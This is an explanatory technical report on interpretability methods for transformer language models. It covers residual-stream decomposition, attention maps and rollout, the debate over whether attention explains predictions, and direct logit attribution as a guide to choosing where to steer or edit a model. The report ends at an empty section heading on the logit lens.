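# Layer attribution and attention maps for locating and explaining interventions in language models

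## Where one can intervene in a language model, and what there is to explain

Layer attribution methods score how much each layer of a neural network, or part of a layer, contributes to an output. An attention map is a coloured grid that shows which earlier words one small unit of a language model draws on as it processes the current word. Both are tools of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which AI researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Increasingly, they also change the models they study, for instance by adding a vector to a model's internal state to make its answers more cheerful, or by altering some of its weights so that it gives a different answer to a factual question. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, divides methods into those that locate the responsible parts of a model and those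 that act on them. Attribution and attention maps help researchers decide where to make a change and, afterwards, find out what it did.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. For example, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the prompt "Big Ben is located in" on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Suppose for simplicity that each of the five words is one token. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Every layer contains an attention block, with several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP block (or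 feed-forward network).

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For the token at position *i*, after the last of *L* layers with *H* heads each, that gives

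$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{head}_i^{\,l,h} + \mathrm{MLP}_i^{\,l}\right)$$

where $x_i^0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the individual heads and MLP blocks. Layer attribution rests on this formula, because a sum can be split into its terms. The formula does leave something out. Models rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that this step is linear only if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. The division into terms is therefore exact only under that condition.

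Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. From the residual stream, a head computes a query vector at the current position *i* and a key vector at each position *j* up to and including it. The match between query and key determines the attention weight $A_{ij}$, that is, how much the head reads from token *j*. A separate matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from the tokens it reads:

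$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The softmax function makes the weights positive and sum to one, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Researchers call the part of a head that computes the weights the QK circuit, and the part that determines the content it copies the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. In the example, a head at the token "in" might place 0.7 of its weight on "Ben". This weight doesn't show whether the head copies the landmark's city, the fact that the word is part of a name, or almost nothing.

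An MLP block works on one position at a time. One matrix projects the residual stream onto a large set of neurons, a nonlinear function sets how active each neuron is, and a second matrix turns the activations back into a vector. Each neuron contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by its activation, so the residual sum can be split into the contributions of single neurons. In this report, a component is a head, an MLP block or a smaller unit such as a neuron. An intervention point is the layer, component and token position at which someone changes the model's activations or weights.

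### Choosing a score, and two ways of plotting

At the last position the model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column $u_w$ for each token *w* in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score per token, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Before anyone can attribute an output to layers, they have to reduce it to a single number. The usual choice is a logit difference:

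$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{London}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) = x_n^{L}\cdot\left(u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Paris}}\right)$$

where *n* is the last position and $x_n^L$ stands for the residual stream after its final rescaling. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how models encode causation and antithesis, uses the same construction with "able" and "unable" as the two answers.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this score more than the alternatives they compare. It isolates the choice between London and Paris, because a component that raises the logits of all city names equally does not change the London logit minus the Paris logit. Apart from the rescaling, it is also a linear function of the residual stream, so the components' contributions add up. Probabilities are not linear in this way. If the other logits stay fixed, adding 2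 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%, so the same component would look decisive in one prompt and trivial in another. Accuracy is even worse for exploration, because it does not change until some threshold is crossed.

The logit difference can also mislead. If a run starts out strongly favouring "Paris", any change that simply damages the model will flatten its predictions and lower the "Paris" logit. The difference then moves towards "London", even if the damaged component carried no information about London. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two logits separately to catch this.

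A layer-by-token heat map has a row for each layer and a column for each token, so the map for the Big Ben prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 26 rows and 5 columns. The colour of each cell shows how far the score moves when a researcher changes the residual stream, or one type of component, at that layer and position. The choice of score affects the map. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared two such maps for factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and found a stronger effect at the last token of the subject when the score was probability than when it was logit difference.

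An attention map shows the attention weights for one head in one layer. Each row is a token, each column is a token it can attend to, and colour shows the weight. Each row sums to one, and the cells for later tokens are empty because a token cannot attend to those after it. The map does not depend on any output score, so for a given head and prompt it would look the same whether the researcher wanted to explain why the model favours "London" over "Paris" or "the" over "a".

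### Kinds of intervention

Each common way of changing a model from inside acts on an identifiable part of the formulas above.

- Adding a steering vector changes the residual stream during a run. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the operation as $h + a\|h\|w$, where *h* is the residual stream at some layer, *w* a direction of length one and *a* the strength. To make a model's reviews more positive, one could take *w* from the average activation on positive reviews minus the average on negative ones.
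- Ablating a component replaces its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a researcher might silence a head that helps to produce "Mary" and see whether the model still gives the right name.
- Reweighting attention changes the numbers $A_{ij}$ and leaves the OV circuit alone. Someone might double the weight that certain heads give to the words "answer in French" in a long prompt, then rescale the row so that it sums to one again.
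- Editing weights alters a small, chosen set of parameters, for example the second matrix of one MLP block, so that "The Colosseum is in" leads to a city other than Rome.
- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, such as conversations in which the assistant declines dangerous requests, and usually shifts a great many weights at once.

Steering, ablation and attention reweighting leave the weights unchanged, so the original model returns as soon as the researcher stops applying them. Weight edits and fine-tuning persist across all later prompts. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that fall between these two, training only a selected head, block or matrix and freezing everything else. In ordinary fine-tuning, unlike the other interventions, nobody chooses where to intervene, so researchers have to find out afterwards where the model changed.

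### Three questions with different answers

People who ask "where" a model handles a concept may want to know where the information is present, which components the behaviour depends on, or where a change will have the intended effect. The usual tool for detecting presence is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations at one layer. An accurate probe shows that the activations correlate with the property but, as Ferrando and colleagues note, it does not show that the model uses the information for its predictions. To establish dependence, researchers have to remove or replace part of the model's computation and observe how the output changes. A component that the behaviour depends on may still be a poor place to intervene, because later layers may weaken or undo the change.

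The Big Ben prompt shows how far apart the answers can be. The landmark's name is present in the embeddings of "Big" and "Ben", before any layer has run. The model makes its prediction at "in", and only attention moves information between positions, so the prediction must depend on at least one head above the embeddings that carries information away from the name. Billa tried to control the answer by steering it towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B (counting from 0) produced the continuation "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect.

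That demonstration consists of a handful of completions, but Billa also ran a broader test on the same model. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers did not change the probability of the target answer. The proposed explanation is that a steering vector works when the unembedding matrix would turn it into the target word, and in early layers the direction that separates the two groups of prompts does not yet line up with that word. This suggests that some ways of reading a layer do predict where steering works. Choosing the layer with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate layers, gave at least 99.7% of the best achievable effect for four of five types of task, but only 0.1% for the fifth, geography.

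Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the best layers for detecting emotions with the best layers for steering towards them, in three models that accept text, audio and images. Probes detected emotions best at layers 27, 25 and 10 respectively, whereas steering worked best at layers 20, 15 and 19. The paper's headline figure, a roughly 26-fold gap in steering effect, needs some care because it compares steering at four layers together with steering at one. When only one layer was steered at a time, the joy vector raised a classifier's joy rating of the generated text by 0.152 at layer 18 and by 0.021 at layer 27, about a sevenfold difference. That comparison used 30 prompts, and the confidence interval for layer 18 just includes zero. In the third model, steering for joy at four layers had no measurable effect, so its "best" steering layer deserves little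 weight. The mismatch in the other two models is harder to dismiss, and researchers who edit weights have found a similar mismatch between the layers that localisation picks out and the layers where edits succeed.

Even within a single layer, the best vector for detecting a concept can differ from the best vector for changing it. A good probe gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely, because this variation blurs the classification, but a steering vector doesn't need to. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous range of directions, from one that corrects fully for this variation to the plain difference between class averages, and compared their steering effects when each disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60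 combinations of layer, model and concept.

### The order of the work

Because the answers differ, work on an intervention normally goes through several stages, which we can call screen, measure, intervene, trace and check. Screening saves computation. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so a 20-token prompt gives 20,480 combinations of head and position, each of which would need its own run to test properly. Gradients estimate how the score would respond to a small change anywhere in the model, so they can roughly rank all the combinations at once. Zhang and colleagues describe gradient ranking as a common first step before causal tests. *Conversations* (2025), a steering study, used a gradient-based estimate with the logit difference between a desired and an undesired token as its score.

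Researchers then measure the remaining candidates directly, most often with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and records the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting coarsely, with the whole residual stream at each layer, before moving to heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. These measurements narrow down where to intervene, but they show what the output depends on rather than how well an intervention will work, so it is sensible to try the intervention itself at several neighbouring layers and strengths.

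Tracing an intervention means following its effect through later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered at a single layer where its probes performed close to their best, and saw no change in behaviour. The effect appeared at the target layer but faded within a few layers. The paper attributes this to self-repair, the tendency of later components to compensate for a disturbance. Steering across a range of layers carried the effect through to the output.

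Checking an explanation means testing whether it holds up on new prompts, whether unrelated behaviour has shifted, and whether the chosen vector did anything that an arbitrary one would not. For the last check, a random vector of the same length is an easy control. At layer 27, the joy vector of Wang and colleagues raised the joy rating by 0.021, and a random vector raised it by 0.019.

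## Drawing an attention map and testing what it explains

A language model computes attention weights whenever it runs, so attention maps take little extra computation, and researchers often look at them before trying more demanding methods. But every head in every layer has its own matrix of weights for each prompt. BERT-base, an older Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads, produces 144 matrices per text, each with 16,384 cells if the text has 128 tokens. Anyone who draws a map therefore has to select a few heads, average over many, or combine the layers in some way, and each of these choices affects what the map appears to show.

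### Selecting and averaging heads

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an open-source tool that displays attention at three scales. The attention-head view prints the prompt in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) explains that colours identify the heads and heavier lines stand for larger weights. Its example is a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 that attends mainly to the previous token. The model view shows all heads in all layers at once, which helps in finding the few worth a closer look. The neuron view shows how individual entries of the query and key vectors influence a weight. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) uses these views to detect bias, locate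 relevant heads and link neurons to behaviour.

One prompt is rarely enough to tell what a head does. In "Big Ben is located in", a head that attends from "is" to "Ben" might be attending to names, or it might always attend to the previous token. Other prompts are needed to tell which. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots the query and key vectors from many inputs in one shared space to show a head's general attention patterns. Its examples come from BERT, GPT-2 and an image model.

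Averaging an attention map over heads saves space but can create patterns that no head has. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and another puts 0.9 on the first token of the prompt, their average puts roughly half on each. The average also hides which head has which pattern, a serious problem for locating an intervention because a researcher needs to know which head to silence or reweight.

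### Rolling attention back to the input

Column labels are also less reliable in maps from higher layers. The column labelled "Ben" in a map of layer 20 refers to the residual stream at that position, and 20 earlier layers of attention may have added information from "Big" to it. A large weight in that column therefore doesn't show that the head uses the word "Ben".

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace the weights back to the input tokens, which they call attention rollout. It takes three steps:

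1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in layer *l* to get a single matrix $W_l$.
2. Mix it half and half with the identity matrix, $A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$. The identity stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward unchanged.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices together, from the top layer down to the layer nearest the input: $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$.

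Two tokens and two layers are enough to see how this works. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is always (1, 0). Suppose the second token's row is (0.8, 0.2) in layer 1 and (0.4, 0.6) in layer 2. After mixing with the identity, these rows become (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8), and the product is

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.52&0.48\end{pmatrix}$$

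The 0.52 is the sum over two routes. The second position can read the first token directly in layer 2, which contributes 0.2, or keep its own vector in layer 2 after reading the first token in layer 1, which contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The raw map of layer 2 shows only 0.4 for the first token. Without the identity matrix the result would be 0.88, so it depends heavily on the assumption that attention and the residual stream contribute equally, which need not hold in a trained model.

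Abnar and Zuidema also tried a variant, attention flow, that treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could pass from each input token. The smallest weight along a route limits how much the route can carry. In the two-token example, flow gives 0.6 for both tokens. These values don't sum to one, and they separate the tokens less sharply than rollout does, as the paper also observed on real sentences. Flow is much slower because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the second power for rollout.

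To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the model must rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token, ranked the words by how much the predicted probability changed, and compared this ranking with the ranking by attention. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The raw weights of the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, which makes sense because information from different words has not yet been mixed before that layer.

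The gain nearly disappeared on a larger pretrained model. On 100 film-review sentences, the last-layer correlation with a gradient-based ranking in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that the evaluation used no benchmark in which the relevance of words was known independently of the model, and that it compared rollout only with raw attention, not with other methods for assigning relevance. The method it proposed scores each head by propagating relevance back from the output, combines these scores with gradients, and removes negative contributions at each layer. Unlike rollout, it gives a different map for each possible output.

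Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow will be biased towards the start of the text in models where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in current language models. Their own small model had no such restriction. The bias can be large even when every head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. With three tokens, rollout assigns 0.32 of the third position to the first token and 0.24 to the second after two layers. After 26 layers, the depth of Gemma-2-2B, it assigns more than 99% to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema recommend first correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

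### Large weights that carry little

Rollout treats an attention weight as the share of information that passes between two positions, but a head first transforms each vector through its OV circuit, and the result may be long or short. If a head places a weight of 0.9 on a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, that token contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long. An ordinary attention map would show the first token in a dark colour and the second as almost blank.

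Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to plot the length of the weighted vector in place of the weight:

$$\text{contribution of token } j \text{ at position } i = \lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector after the OV circuit has transformed it. They applied this to BERT-base with 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Within a typical head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their mean, so for many tokens the two kinds of map would look similar. In the most variable head, however, the shortest vector had length 0.96 and the longest 12.66.

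The difference mattered most for the tokens that attracted the most attention. BERT's input contains a separator token between passages. Clark and colleagues had found earlier that many heads place very large weights on this token, although changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' transformed vectors are short. Across heads and texts, the correlation between a separator's weight and its vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The large weights and short vectors largely cancelled out, so the separator contributed little.

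This supports an explanation that Clark and colleagues had suggested. The weights in each row have to sum to one, so a head cannot stop attending when no token is relevant, but it can put its weight on a token that adds almost nothing to its output. Researchers call tokens that collect weight in this way attention sinks. In models that generate text, the usual sink is the first token of the prompt, the only token that every position can attend to. The results for BERT's separators do not prove that first-token sinks work the same way, but they can be checked the same way, by plotting the vector lengths and seeing whether the dark first column fades.

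A sink can hide the differences between the other weights in a map. In the row (0.85, 0.03, 0.10, 0.02), the last three cells look equally pale on a common colour scale. Dropping the first token and rescaling the rest gives (0.20, 0.67, 0.13), which shows a preference for the third token. But the rescaled map exaggerates how active the head is, so the original total of 0.15 should be reported with it. Sinks also complicate interventions on attention. Removing the weight on the first token and rescaling the row multiplies every other weight by 6.7, so a head that was almost idle starts to write a good deal into the residual stream.

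Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT reduces the contribution of other uninformative words in a similar way. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, matching source words to their translations was also more accurate when based on vector lengths than on attention weights.

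Length is still an incomplete measure of a token's effect on the output. Two tokens may contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel, or a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the choice between "London" and "Paris". A norm-weighted map, like an ordinary attention map, also stays the same whichever output one wants to explain.

### The debate over attention as explanation

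In 2019 and 2020, researchers disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the experiments used a kind of model that is now less common. In these models, a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, for example that a film review is negative.

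Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the first idea, they compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. The average was at most 0.47 for any of their datasets.

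When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, agreement rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports posts. The probable reason is that a BiLSTM vector contains information from the surrounding words, so the weight on a position is not a weight on that word alone. They acknowledged that noise from the many irrelevant words in a text could also lower the correlations. But noise would also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out, which was generally higher.

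For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the model's attention weights. In one negative review, the model placed much of its attention on "waste". They constructed weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review remained 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found alternative weights that likewise barely changed the output. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, it relied on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the result.

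Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, leaving aside how these vectors relate to the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights were somewhat informative. But in 84 to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision of their hierarchical recurrent models, which typically attended over ten or fewer sentences.

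They then removed vectors one at a time until the decision changed. If attention ranks the vectors well, removing them in that order should change the decision after few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, a ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This matches Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders, and together the two results suggest that attention's poor rankings are due more to mixing than to attention itself.

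Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but rejected the test with alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights for each text separately. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of 179 weights produce the same output. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

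Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests of their own. In one, they forced the model to attend equally to all words. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news classification, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes classification. They concluded that tasks like news classification can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the model hardly needs attention for them.

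In another test, they took the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and imposed them on a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of no use to a different model. They also trained a complete adversarial model to imitate the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible, and tested its weights in the same way. The F1 scores were:

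| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | Long film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful to the simple model in all four tasks, while the adversarial weights did badly in every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter think the original weights are hard to replace in that task because a few words in the records are so indicative, and the adversary had stayed closer to the original weights there. So attention had captured something real about which words matter. But their adversarial training also produced models that predicted as well as the original while attending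 quite differently, which confirms part of Jain and Wallace's case. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether we want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which correctly describes how the model reached its output.

Faithfulness matters most when planning an intervention, and Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that attention is therefore the wrong tool. They cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to place little attention on certain words while still relying on them. Methods such as gradients and leaving words out are designed to show which input words a prediction depends on. These methods are easy to run and follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes a single step in the middle. But Bastings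 and Filippova do not endorse any particular alternative, and they note that removing words can produce unnatural inputs, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the missing word's importance.

Later research has weakened some of the evidence without settling the dispute. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports that Neely and colleagues found poor correlation among several established measures of importance. Disagreement with gradients is therefore weak evidence against attention, since the gradients may be wrong. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, ranked vectors by attention weight and measured how much information the vectors at each rank carried about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and one common form of attention, higher-ranked vectors tended to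 be more informative, but the ranking became unreliable when the weights were close together. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments and neither has definitive theoretical support.

Plausibility has to be tested with people. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 participants into nine groups and showed them the predictions of a network that identifies birds in photographs. Five groups also saw heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. They were no better at predicting when the network would be right or wrong than a group that saw no explanation. They rated the maps' usefulness at about 2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6 to 7 for explanations based on concepts or on what would have changed the answer. Despite its title, the study did not test attention weights.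 The heat maps came from gradients and similar methods, and the network was not a transformer. The study is better evidence that people learn little from heat maps in general, which is a reason not to judge an attention map by how convincing it looks.

### What carries over to transformers

The experiments with BiLSTMs don't transfer directly to language models. Serrano and Smith pointed out that they had looked only at the final attention layer and had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention, in which every position attends to others. Their measure, whether the model's decision changes, is also too crude for a language model, where almost any change might alter the top choice among tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

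The finding that attention is often dispensable clearly doesn't carry over to transformers. A BiLSTM can move information between words without attention, but a transformer can't. Even in older translation models, where the output depends on matching words across two sentences, Bastings and Filippova cite research showing that equal attention weights substantially reduced quality.

The problem of mixing does carry over to transformers, and it gets worse with depth. A BiLSTM classifier mixes information once before its attention layer, but a transformer has mixed it 20 times by layer 20. As a result, raw attention weights above the third layer of Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model were almost uniform and gave little indication of which words mattered.

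Different weights can also lead to the same output in a transformer, as simple arithmetic shows. A head's transformed vectors for three tokens might be just the numbers 1, 0 and −1. If the head places half its weight on the first token and half on the third, it outputs 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If it places all its weight on the second, it also outputs 0. The two maps are completely different, but later layers receive the same output. In general, this can happen whenever a row of the map has at least two more weights than each transformed vector has numbers. For a head that works with vectors of 64 numbers, that includes any position that can attend to more than 65 tokens.

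In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to solve this problem by splitting each row of weights into a part that affects the head's output and a part that does not. They keep only the first part, which they call efficient attention, so two rows that produce the same output have the same efficient attention. On four of the earlier classification tasks, efficient attention gave almost the same predictions as the original weights, and substituting very different efficient weights changed the predictions. The paper presents its mathematics as applying to transformers, but these experiments used the BiLSTM set-up from 2019.

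The method removes the ambiguity, but its results are harder to interpret than Naim and Asher suggest. In the three-token example, both rows become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the efficient map shows equal attention to all three tokens even when the head attended to only one of them. Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative and therefore form a proper distribution. This is not always true. With the same three tokens and original weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the efficient weights are about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

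In a transformer, an attention map is most useful for describing which positions one head attends to at one layer. It can suggest heads to test causally, such as one that attends to a landmark's name from the position where the model predicts the landmark's city.

### Why a head attends where it does

Even a perfectly reliable map would not show why a head attends to "Ben" and not to "located". The reason matters for interventions because a vector added to the residual stream changes the queries and keys of later heads, and may redirect their attention as a side effect. BertViz's neuron view partly explains a head's attention by splitting the match between a query and a key into its individual entries, but these entries rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise.

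In 2025, researchers at Anthropic went further and attributed attention scores to pairs of features. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that is active when the text has some recognisable property, such as mentioning a landmark. The score is the quantity that enters the softmax, and the key to the method is that it depends on the two positions in a simple way:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

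where $W_{QK}$ combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. If $x_i$ is approximately a sum of features $f_a$ with strengths $u_a$, and $x_j$ a sum of features $f_b$ with strengths $v_b$, the score splits into one term for each pair:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a}\sum_{b} u_a v_b\, \frac{f_a W_{QK} f_b^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

In an invented example, suppose a feature for "a place name comes next" has strength 2 at "in", while at "Ben" a "landmark" feature has strength 3 and a "first name" feature has strength 1. If the head's matrix gives the place-name feature a value of 0.8 when paired with "landmark" and −0.4 when paired with "first name", the terms are 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 and 2 × 1 × (−0.4) = −0.8, for a total score of 4. One could then say that the head attends from "in" to "Ben" because a place name is expected and "Ben" is part of a landmark's name, even though "Ben" being a first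 name lowers the score.

A score of 4 means little on its own, because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. If "located" has a score of 1, the head gives "Ben" about 20 times as much weight ($e^3 \approx 20$). Adding 2 to every score would leave the map unchanged. Explaining the difference between two scores is therefore more informative than explaining a single score, as with logits. With an attention sink, for example, a relevant token may receive a small weight only because the first token's score is even higher.

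The split into features has practical limits. If 50 features are active at each of two positions, a single cell of one head's map involves 2,500 feature pairs. Features also only approximate the residual stream, and the part they miss can also contribute to the score. The calculation covers only the QK circuit, so it explains why the head attends to "Ben" but not what it copies from there or what later layers do with it.

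## Dividing an output score among the layers

Several methods can measure how much a head or layer added to the score for "London", which attention maps cannot show. The simplest multiplies each component's output by the difference between the unembedding columns of the two candidate answers.

### Direct logit attribution

Let $d = u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$. Without the final normalisation, a component's share of the logit difference would simply be its output vector times $d$. In many models, however, this last step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. Direct logit attribution takes $\sigma$ from the actual run and treats it as a fixed number. The logit difference then splits exactly:

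$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{London})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) = \sum_c \left(\gamma\odot\frac{c-\bar c}{\sigma}\right)\cdot d \;+\; \beta\cdot d$$

Here *c* runs over the embedding and the outputs of all heads and MLP blocks at the last position, $\bar c$ is the mean of the entries of *c*, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each term in the sum is the direct effect of one component. A layer's share is the sum of the terms for its heads and MLP block.

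Holding the normalisation scale fixed hides each component's effect on that scale. Suppose one component writes a vector of length 3 along $d$, another writes a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, and the normalisation rescales their sum to length one. The sum has length 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6, and direct attribution assigns all of it to the first component. But removing the second component would raise the score to 1, because the normalisation would then divide the first component's vector by 3 instead of 5.

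Negative shares can be as informative as positive ones. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined a model that often failed when the letter it had to predict was A. Direct attribution showed that three heads in a previously identified circuit lowered the score of the right answer. Head 10 in layer 10 lowered it much more than the other two did, and consistently favoured the letter Q.

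The sum covers only what components write at the last position. If an MLP block at "Ben" retrieves the landmark's city and a head later carries it to "in", the head gets all the credit. A toy model with two layers shows the same problem. The input contains a flag *a*, which equals 1. Layer 1 adds 0.3*a* to the score and copies *a* into a part of the residual stream that has no direct effect on the score. Layer 2 reads this copy and adds 2*a* to the score. The final score is 2.3, and direct attribution gives 0.3 to layer 1 and 2.0 to layer 2. These direct effects are correct, but they don't show that layer 2 depends on layer 1. Switching off layer 1 would remove the full 2.3, which is its total effect.

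Direct attribution can also give a component too much credit, because a later component may erase what it wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in a four-layer model. They measured how much of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream at later layers. Nearly all of it remained at the end of the second layer, but only 12% was left after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote vectors in the opposite direction. When they prevented these heads from reading the first-layer head's output, 91% of that output remained, so most of the erasure was a response to what the first-layer head had written.

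In direct attribution, the early head and the heads that erase it both appear important, with opposite signs. Across 30 text samples, the correlation between their shares was −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average. Given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly preferred "bottom" to "top", and direct attribution credited the early head with part of this preference. But when Janiak and colleagues fed that head unrelated text, its share hardly changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to favor "bottom". The same replacement greatly changed the shares of four other heads.

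The study covers one head in one small model, so it does not show how common erasure is. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a head's constant preference for certain words cancels out. They also recommend combining direct attribution with activation patching.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

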